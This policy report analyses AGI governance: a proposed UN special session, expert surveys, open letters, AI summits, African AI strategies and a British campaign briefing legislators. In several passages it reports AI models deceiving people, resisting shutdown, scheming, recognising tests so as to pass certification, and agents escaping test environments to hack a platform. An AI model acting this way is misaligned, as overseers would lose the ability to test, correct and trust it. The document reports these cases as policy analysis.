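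The first premise looks stronger than it did in May 2025. At a UN briefing on July 1, 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa said that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Bengio added that AI now writes most of the code for the next generation of AI, and that some people at AI companies expected AI to be improving itself within two years, though he took no position on the date himself. The premise requires only a realistic chance that AGI will arrive early, so it holds even if the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is right.

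However, Glenn has changed what the warning is about. The panel's report used the term AGI in its usual sense. In slides for the council a year later, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) calls roughly this "early AGI" and notes that some people think it already exists. Glenn now sees the main danger in "mid AGI," which could rewrite its own code and might arrive in two to five years. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the argument harder to test. If AGI in the panel's sense arrived without any of the feared consequences, Glenn could reply that the dangerous kind was still to come.

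The UN's own work on AI supports the second premise. The plan for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI dates from an Assembly decision of September 22, 2024, according to a UN (2025) draft resolution. The Assembly agreed on the terms for both 11 months later, and the panel's first report came out on July 1, 2026, more than 21 months after the decision. Neither body can make rules, and treaties with real obligations can take much longer. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but its first binding emission targets didn't take effect until 2005.

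Glenn did overestimate how long the scientific panel would take to produce its first findings. In Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), a press release from March, Glenn predicted a year, but the panel took about five months from the appointment of its members.

The third premise is partly a matter of emphasis. A resolution about AI in general also applies to AGI unless it excludes it, so the complaint must be that the existing texts give too little coverage to systems that act against people's wishes. That was a fair description of the UN's resolutions in 2025, but less fair to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the terms of reference list among texts on narrower AI even though it was about the most capable general-purpose models. The premise has also weakened since. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel issued a brief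 on the risk of losing control of AI, and the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable systems, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. The brief and the meeting gave the issue attention but did not create any rules.

In support of the fourth premise, the report lists six outcomes that governance should prevent:

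- AGI escapes human oversight for good.
- States or terrorists use it to build weapons of mass destruction.
- It enables attacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems.
- A few countries or companies gain overwhelming wealth and power.
- AGI pursues its own goals and overpowers humanity, or people use it to do harm on a similar scale.
- Humanity loses the benefits of well-managed AGI, such as new medicines.

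Only the first and fifth depend on AI acting for itself. The others are mostly problems of misuse and politics, and some have already started with AI less capable than AGI. That strengthens the case for governing AI but weakens the case for treating AGI separately.

The panel's evidence for loss of control came from laboratory tests in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. A real case followed in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. This was much closer to what the panel feared than a laboratory test, but it was not irreversible. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) paraphrases the scientific panel's September brief as putting the chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm at "slight but real." Nobody can directly test whether a loss of control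 would be permanent, so this premise will remain a judgment about plausibility.

The argument is strongest for inexpensive preparation, such as drafting a treaty. If a treaty takes six years and AGI could arrive in 2030, negotiators needed to start in 2024. Starting early wastes some money if AGI arrives late, but waiting could leave governments without a treaty when they need one. The argument is weaker for a special session, because the report never compares one with alternatives such as giving an existing UN body a mandate to work on AGI.

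### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction?

Glenn opens the case for action in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* with a survey by the "Center for Human Technology" in which half of the AI researchers supposedly see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. Glenn showed the same figure to the council in May 2026.

The name is slightly wrong, and so is the attribution. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, publicized the figure in 2023, but it appears to come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts. That survey went to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Some of them answered a question about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent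 and severe disempowerment." The median answer was 10%, so about half did say 10% or more. But the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. A broader question asked about the same outcome from future AI advances for any reason, and its median was only 5%. Loss of control is one of those reasons, so the broader probability can't be lower. The larger survey in 2023 produced the same two medians. Glenn's figure is real, but many readers will take it to mean more than it does. It would be more accurate to say that about half of the researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

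### The four proposals

The panel wanted the special session to consider four measures. The first was a global observatory that would track research relevant to AGI and give governments early warning of danger. It would draw on the UN's scientific panel and on a UNESCO method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. The report does not explain how the observatory would learn what companies are building. This is a serious gap, because developers have internal models that outsiders never see. At the July 2026 briefing, Ressa said everyone outside the companies gets only what the developers choose to share. Without a legal right to information, the observatory would mostly summarize public announcements.

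The second proposal is an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI, but the report never describes it. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduces the paragraph under that heading in English, but the paragraph only repeats a sentence from an earlier section about the need for robust governance. This looks like an editing mistake, and the Dutch translation has it too. According to the missing text, which appears in Glenn's essay, the system would identify the best methods and certify how developers secure, build and use AGI. This includes verifying that an AGI shares human values, stays under control and does not deceive.

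Nobody knows how to verify that last part. Bengio said in July 2026 that there are still no technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions or laws. The panel's report cites research in which the model Claude 3.7 often recognized that it was being tested. A system that recognizes a test might behave well only until it is certified. For now, a certifier could check a company's security and testing procedures, but could not honestly certify that an AGI is safe.

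The third and most ambitious proposal is a UN framework convention, in which governments first agree on goals and procedures and add specific obligations later through protocols. This one would define levels of risk and match each to an international response, from common standards and licenses to joint research facilities for the riskiest work. It would also set red lines, or tripwires that trigger action when AI reaches a certain ability. The design suits a fast-moving technology because governments can update protocols without renegotiating the whole treaty. But it also lets them agree to the goals and put off the harder obligations, as they did for years with the climate convention.

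The last proposal is only for a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, had already discussed an international AI agency. Glenn thinks AGI would be much harder to manage than nuclear energy because, unlike uranium, it could redesign itself and be smarter than its inspectors. A more practical difference is that inspectors can measure and count nuclear material, while a developer can copy a trained AI model in minutes.

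### The study behind the proposals

These ideas grew partly out of a study by The Millennium Project. In its first stage, the researchers put 22 questions about AGI to 55 experts and prominent figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. According to the publisher's summary of Glenn (2025), in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the 55 include Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. The project's staff turned the answers into a list of possible regulations and models of global governance. In the second stage, 299 futurists, diplomats, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and others from 47 countries rated and commented on them. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, counts 40 regulations and five governance models. (*Primary Institutional Sources*, an anonymous online guide to AGI governance, gives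 229 respondents from 65 countries for what seems to be the same stage.)

A study like this is good at collecting options and finding their weaknesses. A diplomat may notice that no government would accept an inspection rule, or an engineer may see that it can't be carried out. The ratings also show which ideas appeal to people who have thought about the subject. But they can't show how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe or whether a measure would prevent one, because nobody has tried any of these measures on AGI.

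The 299 participants also do not represent experts in general. They were not randomly sampled, so the usual margin of error for a sample of that size, about six percentage points, does not apply. Futurists who agree to rate AGI regulations probably take AGI more seriously than most economists or trade officials do. However highly they rate a treaty, its prospects depend on a few governments, especially those of the United States and China.

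### The objection that new UN bodies are premature

Glenn's essay reports an objection without saying who made it. The objection is that any proposal for a new panel, fund or agency is premature until governments agree on what existing UN agencies can't do about AI, and that such a proposal could also hold up valuable innovation.

Glenn calls this short-sighted. A licensing system or a UN agency would take years to create, and nothing would slow innovation in the meantime. If governments wait, many AGIs may already be spreading across the internet by the time the rules are ready. The essay cites global warming, which the world has failed to stop despite decades of warnings, and the Cold War, when fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements that managed it.

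The reply works against the worry about innovation, since a feasibility study can't stop anyone from building anything. It works less well against the first half of the objection, because Glenn shows that delay is harmful but not that the UN needs a new body. Ressa said in July 2026 that more than 40 instruments for governing AI already exist and that they lack coordination and independent measurement. That supports something like the observatory, but it's also a reason to fix existing bodies before adding an agency. The climate example also counts partly against Glenn. Governments have had a UN scientific panel on climate since 1988 and a convention since 1992, so institutions of the kind Glenn wants do not guarantee results.

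The United States has since made a more fundamental objection. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance." A study of gaps in the UN system would not satisfy a government that objects to global governance in principle.

### What the UN created instead

On August 26, 2025, three months after the AGI report came out, the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The scientific panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms, according to AFP's *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025). It assesses evidence about AI and can report to the Assembly up to twice a year, but it makes no policy recommendations. The July 2025 draft of the resolution restricted both bodies to non-military AI. That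 restriction would exclude military work on AGI, which the Pentagon's new committee is studying.

AGI was not a priority at first. *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025), the speech that launched the Dialogue in September 2025, covered concentrated power, slow rules and energy use but did not mention AGI. The following March, more than thirty signatories of the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* complained that the scientific panel's terms did not reflect the urgency of AGI, and asked for one of the panel's working groups to focus on it.

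They didn't get one. Bengio, who had served on Glenn's panel, now co-chaired the scientific panel with Ressa. In a message that Glenn showed the council in May 2026, he wrote that there was "unfortunately no AGI working group," though one group was studying misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Most members worried more about current harms, inequality and human rights. Some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted subjects they considered hypothetical. Bengio expected the first report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. Because the panel works by consensus, it can neglect a disputed risk without anyone suppressing it.

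The preliminary report of July 1 went somewhat further, at least as its co-chairs presented it. Ressa's three headlines were that progress is accelerating, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed." The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters and China has 15%. In laboratory tests, AI systems have deceived people and resisted being shut down. The 40 members wrote the report in about six weeks, and Ressa called it the minimum they could all agree on. Bengio also described how AI might speed up its own development, as one plausible scenario among several. The report barely deals with AGI as such. In the summary by Onmanorama (2026), the term appears only as one of the things people have meant by "AI," although the report does call the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high."

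Journalists at the briefing asked several times why the panel recommended nothing. Bengio answered that governments would trust the science less if it were mixed with policy, and that finding common ground on policy was the job of the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Every member state has a seat, but it is a forum for discussion and can't bind anyone.

The UN has thus built part of the first proposal and very little of the others:

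| What Glenn's panel asked for | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A focus on AGI |
| Observatory | UN Scientific Panel on AI | Continuous monitoring and access to unreleased models |
| Certification | Developers' own safety thresholds | Common standards and outside checks |
| Framework convention | The Council of Europe's convention on AI | Global membership and rules specific to AGI |
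| Study of an AGI agency | The UN advisory body's discussion in 2024 | A study requested by governments |

### Why no special session has followed

When the AGI report came out, The Millennium Project expected official UN briefings within months. Glenn's slides from November 2025 mention a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, where guests discussed the report along with UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General. In March 2026, nearly ten months after publication, the Club of Rome letter still contained a request that the UN send the report to member states and brief them on it. In May, Glenn's list of ideas for discussion included having member states request a special session, which suggests none had done so.

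The campaign has mostly written to people who can't call a special session on their own. Governments have to ask for one. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of members (97 of 193), and the General Assembly can also schedule one by resolution. The Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) lists a strained budget, a contested World Court election and the choice of a new Secretary-General as the main business left in the Assembly's current session, which runs until September 2027. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly sponsored a special session on AGI, and the Assembly has not announced a date for one.

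## Open letters and AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Glenn's campaign for a special session was a small part of a larger effort to make governments act on expert warnings. Scientists and campaigners issued five better-known appeals between March 2023 and October 2025, and governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The appeals became more demanding, moving from a six-month pause to an open-ended prohibition, while the summits focused less on risk. In 2023 governments warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI, but in 2026 they endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

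### Five appeals

The Future of Life Institute published the first open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The signatories also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

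OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point." The letter's reply was "That point is now." Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories, according to Fortune (2023), and the total eventually reached 31,810. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

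Two months later, the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement didn't call for any specific action, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted the world to put as much effort into addressing AI risk as it had put into preventing nuclear war. Critics replied that such letters distracted from harms AI was already causing.

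In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) turned the general alarm into a list of policies. The journal *Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The 25 authors, who include Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, called society's response "incommensurate" with the rapid progress that many experts expected. They pointed out that spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Their main proposals were:

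- Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Developers should have to show that their systems' risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do, and give outside auditors access from the start of development.
- Governments should prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary.
- Strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of ability, and relax if progress is slow.

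The last proposal partly answers the complaint that forecasts of AI risk are too unreliable to use. Governments that disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. But this requires someone to detect the dangerous ability in time, and Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can reveal such an ability but can't reliably rule one out. They also give no calculation for their figure of one third.

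The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organized by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, was the first of these appeals to give governments a deadline. Launched at the UN in September, it urged them to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include Bengio and Maria Ressa, who later became co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security.

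The organizers deliberately left the red lines open, offering only examples such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission. This made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest disagreements. The organizers' own plan was more modest than the call. They suggested that by the end of 2026 governments might pass a UN resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement launching them, neither of which would be an enforceable agreement.

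One month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence. The statement, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed at the launch on October 22, 2025, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute later counted 134,015. The signatories included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever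 to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's announcement named no head of a leading AI company.

Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." In practice it would be a ban until both conditions were met, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support would be enough.

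The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation. That would include anyone who had no opinion or wanted only light regulation, so the 64% is the better measure.

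### What governments signed

Britain announced the first summit on June 7, 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. The statement may have helped, but it can't have been the only cause, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already discussed AI risks with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May. Delegates met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2.

The table compares the declarations from the four summits. The column on promises covers only those made by governments.

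| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Catastrophic risk or loss of control | Main promises | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Every country on the attendance list signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | Joint research on frontier risks; another meeting in 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley | AI might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying itself | Work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
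| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China | The US and Britain | Neither | A platform for AI in the public interest; study of AI's effects on work | Platform launched at the summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations at first, later 91, including the US and China | No major AI power | Neither | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, research and training | Too vague to check |

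The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was unusual for its time because the governments of the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia all accepted that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. But the governments promised only to study the risks, develop their own policies and meet again. Britain produced more tangible results. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government listed a new AI Safety Institute to test models, a scientific report led by Bengio, and safety policies that it had encouraged AI companies to publish.

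Governments were more explicit about loss of control in Seoul than at any of the other summits. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the ministers' statement, which lists deception, manipulation and unauthorized self-copying as ways AI could escape oversight. The ministers also recognized that governments should help identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They planned to work on these thresholds with companies, researchers and campaigners, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This was a weaker commitment than the decision to set red lines reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

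AI companies separately promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk. Several have adopted frameworks that set such thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, requires it to halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The companies have therefore at least partly kept their promise, but each sets its own thresholds, and the red lines campaign acknowledges that somebody would still have to harmonize and strengthen them.

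The Paris summit took place on February 10 and 11, 2025. Its final statement prioritizes narrowing digital divides and meeting the UN's development goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It commends the work at Bletchley and Seoul but doesn't repeat their warnings about catastrophic harm or control. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons (Business Standard, 2025). US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

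Both signed a year later in New Delhi. The number of signatories rose from 86 in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The full declaration, reprinted in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety." The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The nearest equivalent in the New Delhi declaration is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI," which says it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" and endorses voluntary measures led by industry. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

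Companies again made separate pledges. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments," which include sharing evidence about how people use AI. Such evidence is useful for economists, but sharing it falls far short of the Seoul promise to say when a model would be too dangerous.

The United States and China both signed the summit texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, but they did not both sign at the two summits in between. The New Delhi text contains no warning about catastrophic harm, so the Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the four in which both countries accepted such a warning.

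### Why the agenda moved to investment and access

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 is the most obvious explanation. On his first day he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Because the United States hosts most of the leading developers and opposed new restrictions, other governments had less to gain from proposing them. The New Delhi declaration was easier for the administration to accept because its measures were voluntary and it respected national sovereignty.

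But the shift had started earlier. In May 2024, six months before the US election, leaders in Seoul described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals of equal standing, and their declaration called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit." Trump's victory probably sped up and deepened the shift.

The summits' focus changed partly because the host drafts the agenda, and each host had its own reasons for holding one. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety, and it convened the meeting to find the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). South Korea has a large technology industry. Its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, wrote a joint article with Sunak that promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity," according to the Korea Economic Institute, and Korea promised to set up its own safety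 institute. France wanted AI that would "preserve our sovereignty," according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. India was the first developing country to host, and it built the program around seven subjects, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. The summits' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

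France's aims also reflected a wider European worry about falling behind. In September 2024, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China in advanced technology. A background paper from the French presidency, published by IEU Monitoring (2025) just before the Paris summit, called for an "assertive European attractiveness strategy" and for European companies that could become international AI champions. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Strict rules on frontier developers would have applied mostly to American companies, but European leaders hoped to have frontier developers of their own and did not want to discourage them.

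Macron also told the summit that the whole planet should have "just and open access" to AI, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). This appealed to governments that had not been at Bletchley. The number of signatories more than tripled between 2023 and 2026, and most of the newcomers have no frontier developer. Their immediate problem is that a few foreign companies own the technology and may charge too much for it or withhold it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped New Delhi would give such countries a path to influence over AI, but that the week was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments."

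These explanations are hard to separate because either motive alone, competitiveness or access for poorer countries, would have led the French government to move the summit away from catastrophic risk. Comparing Seoul with Paris does suggest that no single government is responsible, since hosts had started to broaden the agenda before Washington changed its position.

### African governments and the case for development first

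A July 2026 study suggests that most African governments are not demanding strict AI rules, even though countries without frontier developers should, in theory, be among the first to do so. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union. They also examined the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union's own.

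They read each document in full because they judged the collection too small and varied to sort by topic with software. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the implementation plans were. They then placed each government's speeches in one of three groups according to how the government balanced development against risk.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish between "proximate" and "structural" safety. Proximate safety concerns the harms of existing systems, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and misuse of surveillance. Structural safety concerns long-term dangers, including extreme concentration of power, the erosion of democratic oversight, and advanced AI that pursues goals that conflict with human welfare.

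All thirteen national strategies strongly emphasize development, but their attention to safety varies. It is high in Nigeria and Morocco and low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's discusses job losses and the power of foreign platforms. Nearly all of the discussion of safety concerns proximate safety, and structural risks are "largely absent" from both the strategies and the speeches. Morocco goes furthest in discussing the risks of advanced AI.

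Governments' speeches did not always match their strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. In 2026, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed summed up the government's public position by saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan point out that strategy documents often contain ambitions a government can't yet carry out. The speeches may therefore be a better guide to what leaders consider urgent.

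The study's collection of speeches covers only occasions where AI was the main subject, and it leaves out some material because of language barriers. The ratings depend on the authors' judgment, and they report no test of whether other readers would give the same ones. The study also has no comparison group, so structural risks might be mentioned just as rarely in Latin America or Southeast Asia. Because "structural safety" includes concentration of power as well as misaligned AI, the study can't show how often governments discuss loss of control in particular. Still, the countries it covers are among Africa's most active on AI, and most others have no national strategy, so attention across the continent is probably lower.

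Calling this neglect understates the case for putting development first. Governments that lack money for clinics, schools and power stations have to choose what to fund, and AI may help them provide some of these services. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu argued in 2025 that Africa should not even talk about AI when it lacks access to electricity. The continent also produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, so domestic rules on frontier AI would apply to almost nothing. Even a government that considered the danger enormous could reasonably conclude that its own rules would barely reduce it, and that a new power line would do more good.

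Iluobe and Selvan accept that limited resources explain part of the pattern, but give several reasons for governments not to wait. Some AI harms have already reached Africa. For example, altered audio and automated accounts worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and in 2025 OpenAI reported attempts to use AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also think the conflict between safety and development is largely artificial, and partly a result of technology companies' influence over government priorities. Finally, they warn that standards and infrastructure are hard to change later. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so others will write the rules that African countries end up with.

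The first of these points is a good reason to deal with disinformation now, but it has little to do with AGI. The last is more relevant, because taking part in negotiations costs far less than building a national regulator. Africa has 54 votes in the UN General Assembly, more than half the number needed to request a special session, so African governments have more influence over global rules than their share of the AI industry would suggest. The case for putting development first is a good reason to spend little on frontier AI at home, but it is a weak argument against supporting international rules that other countries would mostly pay for.

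### What the signatures achieved

No major developer carried out the pause called for in the 2023 letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the United States came to meeting the letter's other demands. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lasted less than 15 months. The EU's AI Act binds developers of the most capable models. But the European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the first letter, so the letters could have influenced only its later drafts.

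The summits produced some lasting institutions, as the issue-attention cycle would predict. Britain's institute still tests frontier models, although the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has also continued, with a first full edition in January 2025 and a 2026 edition that recognized red lines as an emerging idea in AI governance. These institutions produce evidence that could inform future laws, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model.

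The red lines campaign hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines in New Delhi, but they did not. Its organizers say they have since engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries, and that the same six dangers, including loss of control, came up independently in each of their workshops. People who attend a workshop on red lines already take the idea seriously, so their governments may not share this agreement. The organizers also count Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris. Declarations made in New York in September 2026 kept attention on the subject, but as of early December, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, there is still no enforceable international agreement on red lines.

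Signatures made it respectable to discuss extinction and loss of control. Before 2023, a minister who raised either might have seemed eccentric. By the end of that year, the United States, China and 26 other countries had signed a declaration warning of catastrophic harm. Officials can still cite that warning, but later declarations show how easily governments can stop repeating it.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of progress, since signing required most people and governments to give up very little. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, and their companies then built more powerful models. A prince, a retired admiral or a physicist can call for a ban on superintelligence without giving up anything, but the governments of the United States and China, which could impose one on most of the leading developers, would have to accept slower progress and trust each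 other to comply. Neither has agreed to do so.

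## ControlAI's briefings of legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, wants an international ban on superintelligence. Its leaders think legislators neglect the danger mainly because nobody has explained it to them. Most of the legislators it has met had never heard of the extinction statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in 2023. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour (2026) call awareness "the bottleneck" and report that one honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. Since late 2024, ControlAI's staff have been trying to brief every legislator in Britain. They have won many signatures, some debates and a bill, but no law has passed so far.

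### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025) writes that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to strangers worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up. She also tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

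Her account doesn't give the share of legislators who agreed to meet. Westminster and the three devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, and ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) suggests that its staff contacted every member. If they did, about one in eleven accepted.

The briefing lasts 45 minutes. García Martínez thinks few people would believe an unknown campaigner who said AI could cause extinction, so she shows legislators the 2023 statement and lets them read the names. Then she explains why the signatories are worried. Developers train an AI system instead of writing it line by line, so they can't fully explain or predict what it does. She cites experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and points out that makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must show they are safe first. She also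 brings press articles and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

Finally, she asks the legislator to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. In the second, the signatories praise specialized AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban. ControlAI's staff argue for one in later conversations, when they also ask for speeches, parliamentary questions and amendments.

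### What legislators knew, and what held them back

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Some people assumed that if an AI system misbehaved, an engineer must have programmed it to. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

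Their offices have little capacity to learn more. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. The US Congress has a similar problem. In written testimony to a House committee, Noveck (2025) reported that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that Congress's in-house expertise has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. These shortages help explain why legislators know little about technical subjects, but not why they would neglect AGI more than the rest.

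AI specialists had also made little effort to reach them. Akash held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Before the meetings, Akash asked people working on AI governance for advice and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a staffer.

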